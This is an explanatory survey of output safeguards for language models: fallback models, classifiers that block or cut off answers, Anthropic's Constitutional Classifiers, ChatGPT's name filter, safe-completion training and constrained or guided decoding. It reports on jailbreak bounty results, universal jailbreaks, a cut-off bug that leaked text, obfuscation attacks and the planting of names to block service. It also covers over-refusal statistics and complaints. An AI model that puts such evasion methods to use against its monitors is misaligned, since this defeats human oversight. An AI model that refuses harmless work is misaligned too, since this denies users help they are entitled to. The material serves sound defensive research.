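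This can limit harm that nobody could find by reading the answer, such as a secret message that one malicious model hides in ordinary text. It doesn't help if the same attack works on most of the models. It also fails to produce answers if safe models rarely give similar probabilities to the same text, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation for language models. A follow-up method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) always produces an answer eventually, and tries to limit the added risk by identifying and excluding unsafe models.

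### Handing the request to another model

Fallback can work even if the second draft is harmful, as long as the second model can do less damage. In the earlier model, fallback reduces h for the harmful requests that the detector catches, and it reduces v for false positives. Someone with an innocent question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. If that answer is worth 90 percent as much, each false positive loses a tenth of the value that blocking would lose, so the developer can use a much broader detector.

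Generating the answer again with a weaker model works only for harms that depend on the model's ability. A weaker model may be unable to fix a failed step in a dangerous procedure, but it can read Dana Reyes's phone number from the hotel's records just as well as a stronger one.

Anthropic uses fallback in its Claude models. Its own apps switch models automatically, but companies that use Claude through the API have to turn fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* mentions this difference as a complication for independent tests. The switch happens only when a safety classifier stops the model, not when the model itself refuses or a technical fault occurs.

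In Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the default setting chooses the fallback model by the category of the refusal, such as biology or cybersecurity, and by which model declined. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. One such category is requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, for which the developer has to change the prompt. Instead of using the default, developers can name up to three models for the system to try in order. If the chosen model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal, so a busy service also needs spare capacity on its fallback models.

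When a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the text already sent stays in place and a second model continues from it, so the final answer contains text from both models. If the answer isn't streamed, the system drops the partial text, and the second model starts over without seeing it.

Continuing avoids a visible restart, but the user still sees the first model's text, including anything harmful in it. The second model also has to build on that text, and the rollback experiments suggest this is a poor starting point if the answer had already begun to turn harmful. A developer who cares more about leakage than speed can turn streaming off.

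The system also sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided the developer still has fallback turned on. It recognises the conversation by a code computed from the conversation's earlier text. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably stop again, but warns that the system may still try the original model at any time.

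A false positive can therefore affect much more than the question that caused it. If a classifier wrongly stops turn 5 of a 20-turn conversation that finishes within the hour, the weaker model may write 16 of the answers. The intervention then applies to close to a whole session, even if the classifier judges one request at a time.

Developers can see the change because the response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where one model took over from another. Later turns that go straight to the fallback model have no marker, since no model declined them, but developers can still identify them from the usage record. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that a safeguard Fable 5 had at its release in June 2026 quietly weakened its answers about advanced AI development.

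### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic expected many false positives but considered the possible harm catastrophic. Its tests had found that Fable 5 could provide capabilities unavailable elsewhere to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

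Users complained about the safeguards. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had triggered them and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. People repeatedly joked about the excessive caution, and one said that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. A fallback is much less useful when it interrupts a long task than when it answers a single question.

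On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now usually stay with Fable 5, and health professionals can use it for more clinical work.

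Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic says many such requests could serve either medicine or weapons. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A classifier can't determine the purpose of such a request from the text alone, so Anthropic plans to give verified researchers separate access.

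The 85 percent figure measures the drop in how often the system switched models. It doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate, since removing the classifier would have ended fallbacks entirely. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no sensitivity for either version. Its description of the change does suggest that many of the avoided fallbacks were false positives, because the original classifier deliberately covered questions that were almost certainly harmless.

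## Blocking or cutting off the whole response

Some answers are too dangerous to retry or to hand to a weaker model, so the system has to withhold them. It can block the whole answer before the user sees any of it, or let the answer stream and cut it off when a detector flags it.

### What a cut-off answer leaves behind

If the system blocks an answer before displaying it, the user gets only a preset message, and a program that called the model has nothing harmful to store. But every user has to wait until the answer is finished to see any of it.

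A cut-off avoids that wait but leaves a fragment, which can do harm even if the full answer would have been safe. Suppose someone asks about combining two medicines, and the model's full answer would begin, "You can take these together, but not if you have kidney disease." A detector that wrongly flags the topic might stop the answer after "together", leaving the user with the advice but not the warning. A product could delete the last incomplete sentence, but sometimes the warning comes several sentences later.

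Fragments also cause trouble for programs, which may save half a script as a finished file. In Anthropic's interface, the partial text arrives in the same field as an ordinary answer, and refused requests in a batch come back marked as succeeded. An earlier version included no message with the fragment and left developers to write their own, but the interface now includes a short explanation.

The point where the text stops also hints at what set off the detector, which could help someone reword the request.

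### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of a system that stops whole responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to protect Claude against universal jailbreaks, attack methods that each get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that an amateur trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so a method that keeps working matters much more than a single answer.

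The design starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The permitted categories are needed so that the classifiers learn not to flag everything that mentions chemistry.

A model without safety training then writes questions that cover the rules and gives each one harmful and harmless answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents new attacks. Contractors supplied harmless questions to reduce false positives. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

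The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read only the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as that estimate passed a threshold.

Because the system can't take back a stop, Sharma and colleagues gradually changed what they trained the classifier to get right. The prediction they compared with the correct label at token t was

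p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s₁, …, s_t)

where ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, each score counted separately. By the end, only the highest score so far counted. If a harmless answer scored 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tokens, the late-stage predictions would be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. The classifier thus pays for a single spike at every later token, which suits a system where one spike ends the answer.

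To test a prototype, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best report contained answers to five questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's, and the best participant got such answers to six across several reports.

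Sharma and colleagues also used these results to estimate the effect on someone who needs help with a long procedure. They assumed a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but an attack that works on one question will often work on the next.

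The prototype was also far too strict to use, refusing about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website. The test exposed a separate fault in the software that cut off answers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered that the software had kept sending up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier flagged the answer. That is enough for several steps of a procedure, so developers have to test the cut-off as well as the classifier that triggers it.

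Anthropic built a practical version by using a smaller model for the classifiers, adding many more permitted categories and resetting the thresholds. Automated attacks with questions about chemical weapons succeeded 86 percent of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4 percent against the guarded one. The classifiers required 23.7 percent more computation. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic notes was not a statistically significant increase.

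These rules covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent. How often innocent users are affected therefore depends heavily on how many subjects the rules cover.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By its count, 339 serious participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, the participants had the advantage of an automatic grader that told them at once whether an answer was good enough.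 Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have updated them and investigated users who kept setting them off.

### Screening everything cheaply and checking again

This design could miss harmful answers that look harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the rest of the conversation.

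In the same study, two attacks that hid the content of the exchange lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32 percent with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way may therefore get wrong answers, though the difference between the two scores suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If they cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

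c₁ + e × c₂

In their first two-stage system, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10 percent of exchanges. On average, the system therefore used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 percent, of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that, so the next saving had to come from there.

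The final system therefore uses a probe as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier.

A second stage also lowers both the share of harmless exchanges blocked and the share of harmful ones caught. Suppose the first stage flags a share t₁ of harmful exchanges and f₁ of harmless ones, and the second stage flags t₂ and f₂ of the harmful and harmless exchanges it receives. The whole system then catches t₁ × t₂ of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks f₁ × f₂ of harmless ones. With t₁ = 0.98 and t₂ = 0.95, it catches 93 percent of harmful exchanges, which is less than either stage alone. The first stage should therefore flag generously, since a flag there doesn't by itself affect the user. In the final system, the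 probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05 percent of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe flagged.

In the second stage, the system combines the probe's score from the first stage with the external classifier's, giving the probe slightly more weight. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they stopped more attacks than two external classifiers did.

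Two answers can share a harmless opening even if only one of them turns harmful later, so a probe trained to predict the final label at every token will learn to score that opening at about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the probe's score at that point, averaged over 16 tokens. If z_t is −4 in the opening and 3 in the harmful passage, each token in the passage counts about 1,100 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm incurs a large one. This shifts the probe from forecasting harm towards detecting it once it appears.

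Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious jailbreak if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073 percent |
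| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038 percent |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036 percent |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 percent |

The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

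The evidence on security is weaker than the jailbreak rates make it look, because serious jailbreaks were rare. Participants found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system, over more than 1,700 hours. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four, and a drop from four to one could easily be chance. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. This is fairly good evidence that reading the whole exchange helped, but there is little evidence for ranking the newer systems against one another. The rewards, some of the questions and the underlying models also changed between rounds, which may have affected the rates.

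No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nor did any participant find one for the earlier two-stage system that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could do.

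The improvement in refusals also depends on which figures are compared. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop, but the first figure is a rise in refusals in a small sample, and the second is the share of all queries that the new system flagged in a month of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused 0.073 percent of queries in real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The average also obscures the effect on the people most affected, those making harmless scientific requests, which the probe wrongly flagged more often than the external classifiers did.

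### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Unlike a constitutional classifier, which reads an exchange to decide whether to stop a response, a filter that users discovered in ChatGPT in late 2024 reacted to specific names. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that a prompt containing "David Mayer", even in the middle of a long conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. The filter apparently checked ChatGPT's answers too, because it also stopped attempts to have the chatbot work out the name itself.

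Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six blocked names and traces the practice to 2023. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT generated about him, and roughly a month later a reader noticed that his name caused an error in the chatbot. Turley had also complained of a false accusation, but Zittrain had not and didn't know why he was on the list. An OpenAI spokesperson said one of the company's tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. That name worked again within days, but according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, the others still triggered the error.

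The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating a false accusation against Hood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from helping other people named Brian Hood and anyone who pasted in a document containing that name. Masking the name would often have worked nearly as well, because an accusation against "{NAME}" doesn't defame Hood unless other details identify him.

Such a filter also lets outsiders stop the chatbot from working for other people. If a listed name appears in a web page, an email or a shared document, a chatbot that reads the text may be unable to answer questions about it. Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, warned within days that people could use the filter as a weapon, although the news reports describe no attack. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated a similar weakness in trained classifiers, whose false positives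 can be used to block legitimate requests. The larger the unit the filter acts on, the more damage a planted name does, because the user loses one word under masking but the whole answer under blocking.

### Giving only the safe part of an answer

Blocking treats an answer as entirely acceptable or entirely forbidden, but many questions can be answered safely at one level of detail and dangerously at another. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer. This training changes what the model writes rather than intervening on its output, so it can leave an output filter with fewer drafts to block.

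Earlier OpenAI models learned to comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues found that this made the models sensitive to phrasing. The researchers gave o3, a model from early 2025, two versions of a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered one in full and refused the other, although both were requests for the same information.

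Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One grader scores its safety s and another its helpfulness h, each from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

r = h × s

The helpfulness score h includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose a dangerous recipe scores h = 1 and safety s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards (h × s) are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. But a fuller answer with a minor violation might score h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, for a reward of 0.63. Multiplying the scores can favour such an answer over a safe one, unless the safety grader scores small violations much lower.

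Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so the smaller pair is better evidence. Safe-completion training improved the smaller model's safety on requests with an unclear purpose and left it about the same on malicious ones, with a slight decline on those about illegal acts.

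In the controlled pair, the helpfulness score for safe answers to malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of this increase follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition. Human reviews are a better test because the reviewers judged 2,000 pairs of answers without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90 percent of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for refusal training. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53 percent of pairs and less helpful in 30 percent.

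The remaining failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. The graders scored each answer separately, so the results don't measure how much someone could learn by combining many general answers.

### How users react to refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how users experience different kinds of refusal. They asked 480 people to rate eight answers each, 3,840 in all. Every question came with an invented motive, either innocent or malicious. A participant might ask for classic jokes, for example, to fill a light-hearted book or to find material that could offend people.

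The answers followed five strategies: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, a vague partial answer and a full answer. Participants rated them on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. They liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial answers came second, lowering positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusals did. The ratings depended much more on whether the answer matched what participants expected than on whether their motive was good or bad.

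Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers last. Training may therefore teach models to refuse in ways that users dislike.

The study provides little evidence about safety, though, because the questions were mild and the researchers had checked that every answer was harmless. The participants were all in the United States, played assigned roles and saw only single answers. The chatbot's partial answers were deliberately vague but didn't disclose this, so some people may have liked them because they didn't notice that it was withholding something.

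### What partial answers let through

A developer needs a rule for which answers to block and, if it allows partial answers, another for how much detail to leave in. OpenAI had to rewrite its policy on illegal acts to allow partial answers. The old policy forbade anything that resembled instructions, while under the new one the test is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The new policy permits a broad overview of how car thieves work, but two reviewers could easily disagree about when an overview becomes too detailed.

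Partial answers are also harder to test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes answers that open with a refusal or warning and then help with the harmful request, and others that sound cooperative but contain nothing usable. The benchmark scores making a harmful aim seem legitimate separately from giving practical help, so that a warning can't offset dangerous instructions. A clear refusal scores zero on both.

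A refusal written by the model can leak the information it is meant to protect. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with shared data, models had a protected value in their context while adversarial tasks tried to extract it. The value reached the final answer in 52 of 895 trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted it while declining the request. Three of the nine set-ups never leaked the value. Blocking still has an advantage over asking the model to decline politely, because a preset message can't quote anything from the draft.

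*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) provides evidence for both sides. It tested 19 models on 141 protein design requests, in sets of three that posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. On the riskiest requests, nine of 18 leading models gave part of the help, with added warnings or reservations. A test that records only refusals would miss this. The partial help was not necessarily dangerous, because the benchmark assigns risk by the organism or toxin involved, and designing a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards an antidote.

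In the same study, refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across models given identical prompts. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of scientific tools, a refusal at any step ends the whole job instead of making the result slightly worse. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests, but the study also scored each model by subtracting its false-positive rate from the share of risky requests it refused. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions without refusing more of the risky requests.

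Whether to block a response or give a partial answer depends on how many innocent requests the detector flags and how much harm a leak would do. Suppose it flags 1,000 requests, of which 900 are innocent, and a partial answer is 40 percent as useful as a full one. Partial answers then give the innocent users the equivalent of 360 full answers. If 5 percent of the partial answers to the other 100 requests leak something harmful, that is five leaks. Blocking is better if one leak does more harm than 72 full answers do good. Leaking a step towards a biological weapon would easily do that much harm, but leaking a little too much detail about picking a lock probably would not.

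A refusal can also help the user without giving any part of the forbidden answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that still refuses the requests a model should refuse, but steers the reply towards an explanation and safe alternatives. For predictable cases, a developer can write the reply in advance. The hotel could replace any answer blocked for containing a staff phone number with a fixed message that gives the front desk's number. This would help the guest and could not reveal Dana Reyes's number.

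## Steering the choice of each token

Steering is meant to keep the model from writing harmful text, whereas blocking and regeneration deal with such text after it is written. A system can steer by forbidding certain tokens, making some tokens more likely, or altering the activations from which the model computes its probabilities. When steering fails, it can produce odd or false text with no label or refusal to warn the reader.

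### Forbidding tokens

Constrained decoding enforces a fixed rule about the form of a text. Before the model chooses each token, a program finds the tokens that would break the rule and sets their probabilities to zero, which is called masking. The program then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rule forbids the first, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

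The rule can be a list of forbidden words or passages, as in the MemFree filter against memorised text. It can also be a grammar, which defines which texts are valid, much as a programming language defines which programs are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a parser that reads the text written so far and returns the tokens that could still lead to a valid text. The decoding program then masks the rest.

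Masking requires access to the model's probabilities at every step, so outsiders couldn't apply it to OpenAI's models in 2023. OpenAI now offers it as a built-in feature. Developers mostly use it to make a model write JSON, a data format that other software can read.

Masking completely prevents the model from writing any string on the list. The remaining difficulties are what the model writes instead and how much harm the list doesn't cover.

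### Why masking distorts text

Suppose a model starts a text with A 90 percent of the time and with B 10 percent of the time. A rule allows only one kind of ending, which the model would write 1 percent of the time after A and 90 percent of the time after B. Because both starts can lead to an allowed ending, the mask blocks neither, and the text still starts with A 90 percent of the time. After A, the mask forces an ending that the model would almost never have written.

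Now suppose the model writes 1,000 texts freely and the system keeps only those with an allowed ending. It keeps 9 of the 900 texts that start with A and 90 of the 100 that start with B, so only 9 of the 99 remaining texts, or about 9 percent, start with A. Statisticians call this conditioning on the rule. It gives the mix of texts the model would write if it had taken the rule into account from the start.

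The same thing can happen to the umbrella reply. A mask that forbids Dana Reyes's number has no effect until the model has written "Call Dana Reyes on 555-01". It then blocks the last two digits, so the model picks two others. The guest gets a wrong number, possibly that of another employee. A model that had taken the rule into account would have sent the guest to the front desk several words earlier.

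Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the problem with Mixtral, an open model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. They then used masking to impose a grammar that accepted only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With the mask, only 30 percent of the strings ended in 1. The model generated 0 as its first digit about half the time, and after that the mask allowed only 00000.

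They also gave the exact correction. A token's new probability should be

P_new(y_t) ∝ P(y_t) × c(y₁…y_t)

where P(y_t) is its old probability, and c is the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would finish with a valid text. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the system still has to rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example with A and B, the products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives the 9 percent. Masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever it is above zero.

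Nobody can compute c exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible continuations. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates c by trial, and after each attempt it lowers its estimate for the openings that led towards invalid text. On one programming problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 attempts were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another, it did worse than masking, with 69 correct attempts against 363. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging, which is too many for someone waiting for a single reply.

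More recent methods try to learn the correction in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict c from the parser's current state, using 1,000 sample texts for each grammar. The method's output was on average four to five times closer to the ideal distribution than masking's, by a standard measure. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask on, rewarding it for good complete texts.

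### How much quality is lost

The damage is easiest to see when the rule is hard to satisfy. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write short texts without a given vowel. The masked model dropped letters, misspelt words and swapped in lookalike Cyrillic letters. Asked to explain, without the letter "i", how to tie a tie, it wrote about a "necktube" and measured it in "unches".

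Human raters scored the masked texts 3.56 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.68 for unconstrained ones. A new method that usually backtracks slightly after generating a forbidden letter scored 4.52, and raters judged that it followed the spirit of the rule more often. It needed about four times as much computation per output token as masking. On most prompts, ASAp used up its allowance after producing a few words.

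A ban on a vowel affects almost every sentence, so we can learn little from it about banning a few phone numbers. Masking did no harm in a test where the rule forbade code from calling nonexistent functions. On the tasks where the methods gave different results, 22.1 percent of the larger model's programs worked with masking, compared with 21.4 percent without constraints and 25.9 percent with the new method.

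That test also shows a useful way to evaluate steering. Melcer and colleagues gave every method the same random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices, so the texts stayed identical until the filter first acted. A developer who does this can find exactly which replies an intervention changed and compare the two versions of each. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because chatbot companies don't let users switch off the steering or fix the seed.

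Researchers disagree about how much masking harms a model's reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. Asking for the format lowered the accuracy of six open models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models tested lost almost nothing from the request. But one of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, lost an average of 15.9 points when OpenAI's system enforced the format, with the worst results in formats other than JSON. Developers should therefore test the mask on the particular model and format they plan to use, since averages over other models would have missed this failure.

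Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further and argued that masking does no harm if the comparison is fair. With the same prompt and required format, masking matched or improved accuracy across eleven open models. They also proved that masking can't lower the probability of the right answer if the rule permits that answer and the model's preceding reasoning stays the same.

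This proof is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding. In the example with A and B, masking raises the probability of an allowed text that starts with B from 9 to 10 percent, which improves accuracy if that text is the right answer. It also raises the probability of an allowed text that starts with A from 0.9 to 90 percent. Every allowed text becomes more likely, including poor ones that the model would almost never have written. If an exam already marks badly formatted answers as wrong, replacing them with wrong answers in the right format doesn't lower the score. But a hotel guest who gets a plausible wrong number is worse off than one who gets an error message. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the same danger in small models, which may give a wrong answer in a valid format.

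### Harms that no grammar describes

Masking suits rules that a program can check character by character. For example, the hotel could let its assistant send messages only to addresses on a fixed list. A mask would then prevent the model from entering any other address in the messaging tool, where AWS's personal-data filter doesn't act. A list of permitted values is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the developer doesn't have to anticipate every bad case.

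Most harms can't be specified by a grammar. No grammar accepts every safe discussion of a dangerous procedure and rejects every usable set of instructions, since the two can share almost all their words. Banning particular words may not block an idea either. In the party game Taboo, a good player can convey a word without using five closely related ones.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the game using 194 Italian cards. Without being told which words to avoid, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, kept to the rules in 34 percent of its descriptions. Telling it the words raised this to 91 percent, and masking those words and related words raised it to 98.5 percent.

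Another model, or another copy of the same one, then tried to guess the word. When Gemma guessed, its top ten guesses included the right word for 11 percent of the descriptions written under instructions and 17 percent of those written under a second kind of masking, which checks whole words. The mask removed the words without hiding the idea, and may have pushed the model towards more precise paraphrases. This is the goal in Taboo, but it is a failure if the idea itself is harmful. The models were much weaker guessers than people, so these figures understate how much a human reader would understand.

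A word list also blocks innocent uses, so *Antislop* (2025), a tool for removing clichés from AI writing, softens its bans. Its example is a ban on "tapestry" in a sentence that begins "The art of". If the model gives the word a probability of 0.99, a mild setting divides it by 100, to 0.0099. The next choice, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, so the model still chooses "tapestry". In a sentence with good alternatives, it would have chosen one of those. A soft ban is sensible for style but would be a mistake for phone numbers, because the model is most certain of the digits when the real number is in its context.

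### Weighing tokens by how the reply may end

Guided decoding keeps Park and colleagues' formula but replaces the grammar with a judgement about safety. The aim is to write as the model would if it were certain to finish safely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token y_t, given a safe finish, is

P(y_t | safe) = P(y_t) × P(safe | y_t) / P(safe)

where every term also depends on the prompt and the text so far. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it drops out when the system rescales the probabilities. Each token's new probability is therefore proportional to its old one times the chance of a safe finish after it. Researchers call that chance the token's value, V. StreamGuard forecasts much the same quantity to decide when to stop a reply.

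Suppose the model has written "Call Dana Reyes" and is choosing between "on", with probability 0.8, and "through", with probability 0.2. Only 5 percent of the likely continuations after "on" avoid giving out her phone number, compared with 95 percent after "through". Multiplying each word's probability by its percentage gives 0.04 and 0.19. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the chance of "through" rises from 20 to 83 percent. The system steers the sentence before any digit appears, which a mask on the number could not do.

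Three systems from 2021 helped establish this approach. GeDi and FUDGE both used classifiers, called discriminators, to adjust the probabilities of the next token. FUDGE's classifier predicted whether the finished text would have the desired attribute. DExperts used two small language models, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. It raised the probability of tokens that were likely under the expert and lowered the probability of tokens that were likely under the anti-expert.

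Several later methods multiply each token's probability by exp(λV) instead of V, where the developer sets λ to control how strongly V counts. This weighting affects every choice, including choices between safe tokens. If two tokens have values of 0.95 and 0.85, both are likely to lead to a safe reply, but λ = 10 multiplies the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's by 2.7. Over hundreds of tokens, these shifts can alter a reply that would have been safe anyway.

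### Value-filtered decoding

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) replaced the multiplication with a cut-off that forbids any token whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. They proved that this is the smallest change to the model's probabilities that excludes every token below the threshold.

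| Rule | Chance of writing "through" |
|---|---|
| No steering | 20 percent |
| Multiply by V | 83 percent |
| Multiply by exp(λV), λ = 2 | 60 percent |
| Multiply by exp(λV), λ = 10 | over 99.9 percent |
| Value filter, c = 0.5 | 100 percent |

The system draws a small batch of tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and checks their values one at a time. It keeps the first token whose value meets the threshold. If none does, it keeps the one with the highest value, so an attack that makes every continuation dangerous can still get harmful text through.

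The filter's most unusual feature is a limit on how often it interferes with replies that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the model writes 10,000 replies, of which 500 would be unsafe, and the threshold is 0.5. A reply's value is the probability that it will turn out safe, so of the replies whose value falls below 0.5, fewer than half will turn out safe, counting each reply the first time this happens. Safe replies in this group are therefore outnumbered by unsafe ones. Since there are only 500 unsafe replies, the filter interferes with fewer than 500 of the 9,500 safe replies, or less than 5.3 percent.

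In general, if p is the chance that the model answers a given prompt safely, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

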